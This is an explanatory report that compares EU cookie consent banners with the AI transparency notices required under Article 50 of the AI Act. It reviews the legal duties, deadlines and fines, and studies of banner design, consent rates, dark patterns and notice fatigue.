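# Lessons from cookie consent banners for mandated AI transparency notices

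## What do cookie banners and AI transparency notices require, and why compare them?

On 2 August 2026, the European Union began requiring businesses and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and when certain images, videos, recordings and texts come from one. A message required by these rules is an *AI transparency notice*. Lawyers and journalists soon compared these notices with *cookie banners*, the messages on websites that ask permission to store or read tracking data on a visitor's device. The law firm Cooley used the comparison in the title of *AI's 'Cookie Banner' Moment*, a short note on a Financial Times article. In it, Cooley partner Patrick Van Eecke said that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, had largely felt abstract until then, and that consumers would now begin to see labels.

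Others meant the comparison as a warning. FEDMA, the Brussels lobby group for data-driven marketing, published *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026) the day after the duties began. It argued that a decade of privacy notices and cookie banners had left people tired instead of informed, and that AI labels would do the same. FEDMA has a stake in the matter because its members include companies that would have to do the labelling. But the prediction is reasonable, and cookie banners offer a way to examine it. Researchers have run experiments on banners and audited websites for years, and regulators have fined companies over them, while the EU's AI notices have been in use for only four months.

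### How the law produced cookie banners

A cookie is a file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read on the next visit. Websites use cookies to make navigation or transactions easier, or to gather information about what users do, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019). Advertising depends on gathering this information, which also causes most of the legal problems.

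The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, reproduced in La Quadrature du Net's *Telecoms Package ePrivacy Original Directives*, allowed a website to store information on a user's device if it clearly explained the purpose and offered a right to refuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/136/EC* (2009) amended Article 5(3) to require consent instead. A website may now store or read information on a device only if the user has consented after receiving "clear and comprehensive information" about the purposes. Member states had until 25 May 2011 to put the change into national law.

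The rule exempts storage whose sole purpose is to carry a communication over a network and storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A shopping site can therefore use a cookie to remember what is in a basket without asking permission, but it needs permission for a cookie that tracks the shopper across other websites.

Article 5(3) required consent but did not mention banners. Websites had to work out how to get consent, and a message laid over the first page was an easy way to do so. Many early banners merely announced that anyone who kept browsing had agreed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, made that position hard to defend, because its definition of consent also governs cookies. Mondaq's *Cookie Walls And Scrolling Don't Make The Grade* is a lawyers' summary of guidance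 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Under that guidance, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A "cookie wall", which shuts out visitors who decline, fails because the visitor has no free choice. Scrolling down the page fails because it is not a clear act of agreement. JD Supra, a legal news service, adds a practical reason from the same guidance. The law requires consent to be as easy to withdraw as to give, and someone who "consents" by scrolling has no equally easy way to withdraw it.

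The leading judgment concerns Planet49, a German company that ran promotional lotteries and pre-ticked the box accepting cookies. In October 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a box users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to cookies, because consent must be specific.

These rules still stand, but EU legislators have been considering a proposal to let a browser signal take over some of the banner's functions. Rijo (2026) reported in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that the Council had removed the proposal in June and that Parliament had yet to decide.

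### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, though one organisation can be both. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. If a bank rents a chatbot from a software company, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

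The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the four duties in Article 50 as follows. The table omits the exception for AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, because these are largely exempt from all four.

| Duty | Who must act | What the notice or mark must convey | Main exceptions |
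|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | That the person is interacting with an AI system | The fact is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | That AI made or altered the output, in a form that software can read | Help with standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the input |
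| Article 50(3) | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | That the system is in operation | None beyond crime |
| Article 50(4) | Deployers who use AI for deepfakes, or for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes |

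The notice on a chatbot, called an *AI-identity notice*, tells people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. An *AI label* is the visible mark on a deepfake or an article. Article 50(2) concerns *machine-readable marking*, meaning metadata or an invisible watermark that lets software recognise AI-made content. A deployer cannot use this marking to meet the duty to label, because people must be able to perceive a label without special tools.

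Under Article 50(5), people must receive all of this information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", at the latest when they first encounter the system or the content. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from its surroundings. An AI-identity notice must appear at least once at the start of each session. For AI-made content, the duty applies to each item and each new person who sees it, so someone scrolling through a feed full of deepfakes should see many labels.

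How often people see AI-identity notices will depend heavily on the word "obvious". A provider need not give notice when a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise that they were talking to an AI. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), which the technology industry association CCIA published before the European Commission's guidelines existed, called this exception broad and suggested that a very fast and comprehensive answer already points to AI. It also listed disclosure in the terms of service as a possible way to comply. The Commission has since said in its questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, that the exception should be read restrictively because every use of it deprives someone of information. Its guidelines also reject notices that appear only in terms of use, which people often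 do not read. The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and Barata Mir is right that the standard will change with technology and public knowledge of AI. Once everybody expects a chatbot behind an airline's help button, a provider will have a better argument that no notice is necessary there, but not for a synthetic telephone voice that sounds like a human employee.

The labelling duty is narrower than many people think. Under the Act, a *deepfake* must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Text needs a label only if it is meant to inform the public about matters such as politics, health or consumer safety and no one has properly reviewed it. The European Commission does not count a spell-check as review. These limits weaken some of FEDMA's complaints, such as that a resized image or a grammar-checked marketing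 text might require disclosure. Standard editing falls outside the marking duty, and most marketing copy is neither a deepfake nor public-interest reporting. FEDMA's other objection, that misleading material made by humans without AI carries no label, still holds.

Some deceptive AI-made material can also appear without a visible label and without anyone breaking Article 50. A private individual who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity. A platform that merely distributes the clip is not a deployer either, although the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks that providers have embedded.

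### Dates and fines

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, the four extra months were meant to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. An older chatbot that also generated images therefore had to identify itself as an AI from August, but its images could remain unmarked until December. Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need a label. An AI-written article on a matter of public interest does need one if it is published after that date, even if it was written earlier.

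The maximum fine for a company is 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A group with a turnover of 2 billion euros could face a fine of up to 60 million euros, and a small firm with a turnover of 2 million could face at most 60,000. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles some systems, chiefly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Cookie law was much less uniform at first. The 2009 directive required member states to set penalties that were "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but let them decide the amounts.

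### Similar duties outside the EU

Several other jurisdictions have passed similar laws. The dates here are the ones legislatures and governments have set, and such dates sometimes change.

California has had a rule against undisclosed bots since July 2019, but it covers only bots used to deliberately mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial whenever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must repeat the reminder at least every three hours to users they know are minors. A third law, the California AI Transparency Act, requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to give users the option of adding a visible label. The legislature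 postponed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice to users of every age at the start of an interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A separate New York law, effective June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

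China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover more of the distribution chain than the EU's. Providers must add both visible labels and hidden metadata, platforms must check uploads for that metadata and label what they find, and people who post AI-made content must declare it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and to label its output. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

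New York's three-hour rule and the EU's once-per-session rule reflect different guesses about how long people remember that a friendly chatbot is a machine. Neither legislature had much evidence for its choice.

### Asking for a decision and giving information

The comparison with cookies is limited because a cookie banner asks for a decision, while an AI transparency notice only informs. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires both an explanation and a request for consent, but Article 50 of the AI Act requires only an explanation. That is less than even the 2002 cookie rule required, since it also gave users a right to refuse.

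A website may not set advertising cookies if a visitor ignores its cookie banner, because it has no consent, whereas a customer can ignore the line "You are chatting with an AI system" and the conversation continues, with the company's duty met. A website funded by advertising also earns money from each "yes", so it has a reason to push for one. A chatbot operator isn't asking for consent, though it may well prefer that customers not dwell on the notice.

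The two messages also differ in how much they must explain. A banner must explain the purposes of the cookies, and after the Planet49 ruling the website must also disclose how long they last and whether third parties can read them. An AI-identity notice only has to disclose that the user is dealing with an AI. This makes it far easier to read, but a lawful notice can leave out whose interests the chatbot serves or how often it is wrong. The European Commission explicitly states that a notice about emotion recognition need not even give the system's purpose.

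Cookie banners and AI transparency notices share a requirement to inform people, and an assumption that informed people can better protect themselves. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the new duties, states that the aim is for people to make informed decisions and better protect themselves from deception. For that to happen, a lot has to go right between a company showing a notice and a person acting on it.

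### Five conditions for a useful notice

A notice helps a person only if it is present, noticed and understood, tells them something new, and leaves them able to act.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and a chatbot answers when the traveller asks for a refund through the airline's website. A notice that the chatbot is an AI may not help, for several reasons. The airline may have left it out. (*Coverage* is the share of cases needing a notice that carry one.) If the notice is there, in small grey type above the chat, the traveller may be too busy typing a booking number to see it. A traveller who does see the words "virtual assistant" may take them for a job title. Another may read a plain statement that this is an AI but learn nothing, having already guessed it from the instant replies. A traveller who is surprised by the notice still needs a way to act on it to get closer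 to a refund, such as a button that brings a human agent or a published refund policy to check the chatbot's answer against.

A notice helps only if all five conditions hold, so moderate losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose four in five of the travellers who reach each step get past it. Then about 33% (0.8⁵) get any help from the notice. The notice also cannot help more travellers than get past the weakest step. If only one traveller in ten notices the grey type, better wording can help at most one in ten.

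Notices can be useful even if no individual reader acts on them. A company that passes its chatbot off as a human now risks a fine whether or not its customers would have minded, and the Commission counts general trust in information among the aims of Article 50. But the case for showing a message to millions of people rests mainly on what they will do with it, and Article 50 supports that only in part. It requires a notice that is "clear and distinguishable", so that people notice and understand it, and its exception for obvious cases spares them some notices that would tell them nothing new. It doesn't address whether people can act on what they learn, so a traveller who is told they are talking to a chatbot gets no right to a human agent. Under cookie law, a visitor can refuse cookies and the website must comply.

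## How much does the design of a cookie banner change what people choose?

Cookie banners are easy to study because researchers can count how often people use their right to refuse. The usual measure is the *consent rate*, the share of visitors who accept tracking. Published rates range from under 1% to almost 99%, partly because banners differ and partly because studies calculate the rate differently.

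### What a consent rate counts

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recorded how 563 internet users in the United States answered cookie banners, partly during their ordinary browsing. One banner showed "accept", "reject" and "settings" together, without hiding or highlighting any of them. In ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies on about 61% of these banners, rejected them on 14%, closed 22% without choosing, and accepted only some kinds of cookie on the other 3%. The consent rate therefore depends on how one counts the banners that people closed without choosing.

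| Treatment of closed banners | Calculation | Consent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not consenting | 610 ÷ 1,000 | 61% |
| Leave them out | 610 ÷ 780 | 78% |
| Count them as consenting | 830 ÷ 1,000 | 83% |

Closing a banner is not a clear act of agreement, so a European website should use the 61% figure. American websites normally track people who close the banner, so 83% is a better guide to how often their visitors are tracked. The 78% figure is the one to compare with experiments in which everybody had to answer.

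On a real website, many people neither answer the cookie banner nor close it. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One version listed categories of cookies with every box already ticked. Roughly 4,000 people saw it, but only 1,380 answered. Of those who answered, 84% accepted everything, which is about 29% of everyone who saw the banner. Most visitors to the website left within ten seconds.

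Acceptance rates also differ between samples, though sometimes by less than the raw figures suggest. In a French experiment by Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, 83% of participants accepted all cookies on a neutral banner, compared with 61% in the American sample. The French participants could not continue without choosing, and the gap shrinks to five percentage points when the American figure excludes people who closed the banner. The comparison is rough, since people who must choose may choose differently from people who do so voluntarily.

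The design of a cookie banner can change what most people choose. Utz and colleagues obtained about 3 million records from Cookiebot, a *consent management platform* (CMP), which is a company whose software supplies and runs cookie banners for many websites. Among visitors who answered, 99% accepted when websites had ticked all the boxes in advance, compared with 6% when the boxes were empty. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a report by Quantcast, another CMP, that over 90% of a billion users had consented. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which banners those users saw and whether it includes people who ignored them.

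Those websites chose their own settings, so other differences between them may have contributed. The German experiment avoided this problem by showing visitors different banners in rotation, and the result was just as strong. When the boxes started empty, two of the 1,239 people who answered (0.16%) accepted everything. Most people left the boxes as they found them, whether ticked or empty. However, the largest effect in this research came from pre-ticked boxes, which the Planet49 judgment ruled out.

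Utz and colleagues also found that a banner's position affected whether people responded at all. About 37% of visitors clicked on a box in the bottom left corner, compared with 3% for a thin bar across the top.

### Hidden buttons, colours and wording

Many websites without pre-ticked boxes still let visitors accept cookies in one click but make them open a second page to reject them. Critics call this a *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

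In an early study of banner design, Nouwens and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States, mostly students, to install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points on pop-ups that blocked the website and by 23 points on banners that did not. Listing the purposes of the tracking, or the companies involved, on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. These rates mostly leave out ignored banners, because the extension showed them again until people answered or had ignored them five times. The estimates are also imprecise because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the button from blocking pop-ups ran from 15 to 29 points.

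Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found no such effect. They ran two experiments in the UK and preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Participants thought they were judging the look of eight news websites, each of which opened with a banner they had to answer. The eight banners covered every combination of three features: an option selected in advance, a coloured button, and an option reachable only through "manage options".

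In the first experiment, with 228 participants, these features all favoured "agree". People agreed 94% of the time whatever the design, and only 4% of participants ever varied their answer. The second experiment, with 255 participants, used the same features to favour "do not agree". Graßl and colleagues call these designs *bright patterns*. Agreement fell to 53%. Selecting "do not agree" in advance doubled the odds that people would choose it, and hiding "agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour made no clear difference.

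Bielova and colleagues ran their much larger study for the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which wanted evidence to use in its decisions and guidance. In September and October 2022, they asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on three mock shopping websites. Each participant saw one of six banner designs on the first two websites and a neutral banner on the third.

| Banner on the first two websites | Refused or customised cookies on the first website | Did so on the third website, which had a neutral banner |
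|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| No "decline" button on the first page | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | No clear difference from neutral |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons reading "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" | 47% | 36% |

Highlighting "accept" had no measurable effect, while highlighting "decline" doubled the rate of refusing or customising. The right-hand column shows a more unusual result, which is that people's choices on the third website still depended on the two banners they had seen a few minutes earlier, even though everyone saw the same neutral banner there.

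Farronato and colleagues came closest to real conditions. Their participants installed a Chrome extension that showed one of six banners, chosen at random, when they visited a new website. The extension passed their answers on to the website wherever it could, so the answers had consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The rates include closed banners in the total.

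Removing the "reject" option from the banner's first page cut the rejection rate from 24% to about 6% on the assigned websites and from 14% to about 5% in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively, because some people closed the banner or accepted only some cookies instead. Purely visual changes had little effect. Putting "accept" at the top, with or without greying out the other options, raised acceptance by less than 4 points.

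The biggest shift came from a banner that hid "accept" behind the settings button, a design that websites do not use. In ordinary browsing, acceptance fell from 61% to about 18%. Most people who would otherwise have accepted closed the banner instead of rejecting cookies, as the share closing it rose by 30 points and the share rejecting rose by only 9.

### Why the experiments disagree

Hiding the "reject" button raised acceptance by 22 or 23 percentage points among the students in Nouwens and colleagues' study, but by only 5 to 8 points among Farronato and colleagues' participants. Much of the difference arises because far more of the students wanted to reject in the first place. According to Bielova and colleagues, about 45% of the students' answers to the neutral design were refusals, and this fell to 23% when the button was hidden.

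The results are closer to each other when measured as a proportion of refusals. Hiding the button cut refusals by about half among the students, two-thirds during ordinary browsing in Farronato and colleagues' study, and three-quarters on the assigned websites in the same study. In France, it cut choices to refuse or customise by about three-quarters.

Graßl and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this pattern. Participants agreed 94% of the time, so no design could have raised agreement by much. The 95% interval for the hidden button's effect runs from roughly halving the odds of agreeing to multiplying them by 18, which includes the roughly fivefold increase in the odds of accepting found in France. The experiment could not reliably detect an effect of this size, so it is weak evidence against one.

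The results for highlighting "accept" are also compatible. Bielova and colleagues designed their study to detect changes of at least 6.4 percentage points, so they could easily have missed the change of 3 or 4 points that Farronato and colleagues measured.

Studies disagree about how much highlighting "decline" changes people's choices. In France, it multiplied the odds of refusing or customising by about 2.5. Graßl and colleagues tested a coloured "do not agree" button with British participants, and their interval rules out a multiplier much above 1.2. Small samples cannot explain a gap that large, but differences between the banners may. The French participants could finish with one click on the highlighted button, whereas the British participants had to select an option and then press "continue". Highlighting a button may therefore have the most effect when that button is also the quickest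 way to close the banner.

Another possible cause is that earlier banners affect later answers. Each participant in Graßl and colleagues' experiments saw all eight designs, so one design could have influenced answers to the next and made the differences between designs look smaller. Bielova and colleagues avoided this by comparing people who had each seen a single design. Farronato and colleagues also showed each person several designs, but they had found no such carry-over in a pilot. Their findings on this point remain hard to reconcile with those of Graßl and colleagues, although people may remember earlier banners better when they see them all within a few minutes on mock websites than when they see them over a week.

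Habits from outside the experiment are harder to remove. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that many of these studies have small samples and participants who are already used to accepting cookies. It proposes measuring how strongly each button stands out on the screen, without using people's clicks. That could help a regulator spot an unbalanced banner, but it would not show whether the imbalance changed anyone's decision.

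### Closing the banner, or choosing once for all websites

People closed 22% of neutral banners in ordinary browsing, compared with 8% on the assigned websites. The effect of closing a banner is therefore an important part of the design, and many users misunderstand it. On most American websites, closing the banner means accepting cookies, but Farronato and colleagues found that 52% of participants believed it meant rejecting them, while 22% believed it meant accepting them.

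The researchers then estimated how much different rules would be worth to users. They used a model to infer what people want from what they click, correcting for mistaken beliefs about closing the banner. They converted the results to dollars using the extra time it takes to open the settings, about four seconds, which they valued at a wage based on each participant's household income. They also made a simpler estimate of what banners cost. A neutral banner takes 7.3 seconds on average, so a person who answers one on each of 53 websites a week spends about six and a half minutes a week on them. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about $4.

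The model classes 45% of users as "acceptors", 37% as "discerners", who are more inclined to customise, and 18% as "rejectors", who strongly dislike tracking.

| Rule | Estimated weekly value, all users | Estimated weekly value, rejectors |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden; closing means accepting (usual in the US) | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
| Neutral banner; closing means rejecting (the EU norm) | $2.58 | $0.91 |
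| Neutral banner; closing means accepting | $2.65 | −$0.12 |
| Neutral banner; closing means accepting, and users know this | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| All browsers accept everything | $5.81 | $0.37 |
| All browsers reject everything | $4.98 | $5.03 |
| Each user chooses once in the browser | $6.63 | $5.03 |

Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the model measures value from an arbitrary starting point. (A 2026 summary by Farronato and colleagues says that browser-level controls improve welfare "150% more" than banning manipulative designs. That figure appears to come from dividing $6.63 by $2.65, a ratio that the arbitrary starting point makes meaningless.)

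Among banners, the best rule on average is a neutral design that counts closing the banner as accepting cookies. It is worth only seven cents a week more than the EU norm, and people who reject cookies lose about a dollar. Letting users choose once in their browser is worth $3.74 a week more than the best banner whose default users understand. Forcing every browser to reject all cookies would also beat that banner, by about $2, because nobody would have to answer banners any more.

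The dollar amounts are probably too high. The calculation assumes a banner on every website every week, but websites often remember a visitor's earlier answer. It also assumes that the browser presents its single choice fairly and that nobody dismisses it. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, because neutral banners would match the browser setting only if people dealt with each one in 0.64 seconds.

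Most users surveyed also liked the idea of a browser-level tool. In the American study, 62% preferred one, while 13% preferred to choose website by website. In France, 62% said they would be willing to use such a tool and 9% were definitely not interested. Lin (2026) added a follow-up survey to a later version of *Designing Consent* and found that a European sample's attitudes to privacy and consent designs were consistent with those in the United States.

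### What does a click show?

The French results suggest that the share of visitors who click "accept" is a poor measure of how many are happy with tracking. Acceptance was 96% when "decline" was on the second page and 53% when the buttons mentioned tracking. Each person saw a randomly chosen banner, so the two groups should have had similar wishes about tracking. At least 43 people in every 100 would therefore have answered differently if they had seen the other banner.

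The wording "Accept to be tracked" arguably pushes people towards refusal, which would make the neutral banner the fair test. Most people accept on that banner too. Farronato and colleagues conclude that many consumers willingly share their data without being manipulated, and some of their evidence supports this. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept on websites they normally visited than on websites they had never heard of, and they were less likely to accept on adult, political and government websites. People who clicked only by reflex would not make these distinctions. When the researchers asked participants why they had accepted, 39% mentioned trust in the website, 22% convenience and 18% making the website work properly.

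Still, the participants were probably more willing than most people to accept cookies. They had all agreed to let researchers record their browsing for $7.50, which someone who hates tracking would be unlikely to do.

Habit is a more general problem, because people bring it even to a neutral banner. Half of the French participants who accepted said they did so out of habit. The share who refused or customised on the same neutral design ranged from 10% to 36%, depending on which two banners they had seen before it. In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, 94% of answers were "agree" even though the banners mentioned no benefit from agreeing, and participants said they gave their answers little thought. Many of them had spent years on websites where "accept" was the quickest way in, or the only one.

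Surveys also suggest that people accept more often than they would like. In France, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, but only 17% of those who saw the neutral banner refused or customised. Afterwards, 78% of the people who had declined were satisfied with their choice, compared with 48% of those who had accepted. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a record of their answers, and 25 of the 40 did not fully agree that it matched their ideal settings, although 11 of those 25 somewhat agreed. But it is easy to say that one values privacy, and a large group may not mind sharing data, since 52% of the French participants said they were comfortable doing so even without knowing what it was for.

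How much effort people will make is a better guide to how much they care. In ordinary browsing, Farronato and colleagues found that people chose "accept" 61% of the time and "reject" 14% of the time on a neutral banner. Hiding "accept" in the settings cut acceptances to about 18%, and hiding "reject" there cut rejections to about 5%. An extra four seconds or so of effort therefore eliminated about 70% of acceptances and two-thirds of rejections. The unfamiliar banner without an "accept" button may have confused some people, but many clicks on "accept" probably come from people who want to reach the page and don't mind tracking enough to stop. A click on "reject" is stronger evidence of what someone wants, because it usually goes against habit and often takes more work.

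This weakens Farronato and colleagues' finding that treating a closed banner as acceptance has a seven-cent welfare advantage. Their model treats a click as evidence of what the user wants, so if many people accept out of habit, it overstates how much they value being tracked. Even a small correction could eliminate the advantage. The case for letting people choose once in the browser depends much less on what the clicks mean, because most of the benefit is the time people save, whether they accept or refuse.

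## Do people read and understand notices they see every day?

Critics of cookie banners often blame "notice fatigue", a phrase that covers three different problems. For example, three visitors to a recipe website might all click "accept". The first clicks the brightest button without looking at the text. The second reads that "partners" will process data under "legitimate interest" and doesn't know what that means. The third understands that an advertising company will learn which recipes they read, but doesn't think preventing it is worth two more clicks.

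A website records the same click whether someone never looked at the cookie banner, looked but didn't understand it, or understood it and didn't care. A more prominent banner may help the first group, and plainer wording may help the second, but neither will do much for people who don't care.

Researchers have also disagreed about why people dismiss notifications. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security and privacy notifications, reviews earlier experiments on computer users in general. Most found that people dismissed notifications more often than they should. Some researchers attributed this to *habituation*, paying less attention to a message as it is repeated, while others thought people had misunderstood the message or the technology behind it.

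### How long people look

There is plenty of evidence that people ignore cookie banners, but a person can ignore a banner they have seen. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, cite a 2023 industry measurement in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected them and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. Some of the 68% presumably never noticed the banner, while others noticed it and carried on. Surveys don't settle the matter either. Four in ten of the 1,009 German internet users polled for Bitkom's *Cookie-Banner stören Internetnutzer* (2018) said they paid no attention to cookie banners, which could mean either thing. (Bitkom is Germany's digital industry association, and many of its members have to show these banners.)

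Eye tracking is a better test of what people see. Inal, Volden and colleagues (2024), in *My Eyes Don't Consent!*, used it on several banner designs and found that visual attention depended on the banner's design, location, content and options. Utz and colleagues' German experiment also found an effect of banner position. Visitors saw the versions in rotation, so one group can't have been much more tired of banners than the other. Some apparent fatigue is therefore the result of poor placement.

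People who do answer a banner spend little time on it. In Farronato and colleagues' American study, they took an average of 7.3 seconds to answer the neutral banner. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, that is enough time to read roughly 30 words, or fewer if we allow for finding and pressing a button.

People don't read longer texts any more thoroughly. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked the eyes of 48 people, mostly university students, as they signed up for a mock social media service with a 2,000-word privacy policy. The participants thought they were testing the service's usability. They looked at the text for an average of 6 to 8 seconds, depending on the layout, apparently for each of the policy's nine sections. That would total about a minute for a text that takes eight minutes to read. Some participants read carefully, but many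 barely looked at the text.

Participants rated their own carefulness at around 5 out of 10 whichever layout they saw, although eye tracking showed that people looked at some layouts longer than others. Surveys that ask people how much attention they pay may therefore be unreliable.

### What people understand

In Bitkom's 2024 survey of 1,013 German internet users, *Drei Viertel sind von Cookie-Bannern genervt* ("three quarters are annoyed by cookie banners"), 31% said they did not understand the settings and 76% were annoyed by banners. Bećirović and colleagues mistakenly write in their introduction that three quarters of the participants did not understand the content of cookie banners, though they report the 76% correctly later in the paper. At least 45% of respondents were annoyed without saying that the settings confused them, so confusion cannot be the main reason people dislike banners.

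Still, 31% may underestimate how many people misunderstand banners, because people don't always know when they have misunderstood something. About half of Farronato and colleagues' participants were wrong about what closing a banner does, and many of them would probably have told a pollster that they understood cookie banners.

Bećirović and colleagues studied the wording of cookie banners. They extracted the text of 181 English-language banners from popular websites and used an AI model to match each one to a standard list of eleven purposes, such as measuring whether an advertisement worked. They then replaced the original text with plain-language descriptions of those purposes and compared the versions using readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as sentence length and how common the words are. One banner went from a college-graduate reading level to that of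 a seventh grader, about 12 years old. On one of the formulas, 158 of the 181 texts scored as easier to read after the change.

Nobody read the banners as part of the study, however, and a formula cannot measure whether a text contains anything useful. One original banner got a perfect score without explaining what the cookies were for. It stated only that the site used cookies, that anyone who kept browsing agreed to this, and that there was a privacy policy.

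The plain versions can also be long. Bećirović and colleagues' method would usually produce three paragraphs, totalling a little over 200 words, for a banner that mentions cookies and personalised advertising. Reading them would take nearly a minute, about seven times as long as people in the American study spent on a banner. Plain language probably helps people who want to know what they are agreeing to, but most visitors would not read to the end.

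Xiao and colleagues tested what people learned from a privacy policy, and participants answered 63% of the questions correctly. Collapsible sections or short previews made no clear difference to the score. Looking longer was moderately correlated with answering more questions correctly (0.33). Almost 88% of participants correctly answered the question about personalised advertising, compared with 27% for the one about two-factor authentication, a way of securing a login. Most students have seen enough targeted advertising to guess the advertising answer without reading anything, so the 63% score probably overstates how much they learned from the policy.

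### Understanding a notice and leaving it at that

In Bitkom's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents said they did not want to deal with cookie banners at all. Asked what they usually did, 24% said they accepted everything because they couldn't be bothered with the settings, 21% said they accepted everything to get the features this made available, and another 21% said they rejected whatever they could. Accepting cookies to get features is a trade-off rather than a sign of fatigue.

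The remaining third said they chose which cookies to allow, but observed behaviour suggests that far fewer people do. In Farronato and colleagues' study, only 3% of answers were to accept some kinds of cookie and not others, and in the industry measurement, 0.4% of visitors opened the settings. The countries and banners differ, but the gap is so large that many respondents probably described what they do occasionally or think they ought to do.

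Annoyance hasn't grown steadily with exposure, either. In Bitkom's surveys of German users, the share annoyed by banners fell from 55% in 2018 to 43% in 2020, then reached 76% by 2024. Bitkom's *Cookie-Banner spalten Internetnutzer* (2020) also reported that 46% considered banners important information. The questions may have differed between surveys, and banners changed during those years as more websites asked for a decision instead of announcing that they used cookies. People may dislike the newer banners because they are more intrusive, not because they have seen too many.

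People can also reject information they haven't seen often enough to tire of. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 Americans who used AI tools such as ChatGPT. Privacy and security information rarely influenced which tool they first chose, because they often found it incomplete, ineffective or not credible. Ten of the 21 took a tool's popularity as a sign that it protected data better. The sample is too small to show how common this reasoning is. It does show that some people judge a notice useless and look for another clue, and repeating the notice less often would not change their minds.

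### How attention falls with repetition

The idea that people learn to click through consent requests predates the modern cookie banner. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. People were less likely to accept when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that the decision was voluntary. They were more likely to accept when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the legal text many programs require users to accept before installation. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that these licences seemed to have trained people to accept without thinking. This is plausible, but they measured what people clicked, not how much attention they paid, and they described the link to licences as a presumption.

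Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured attention to security warnings more directly in their 2015 study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by scanning people's brains while they looked at repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

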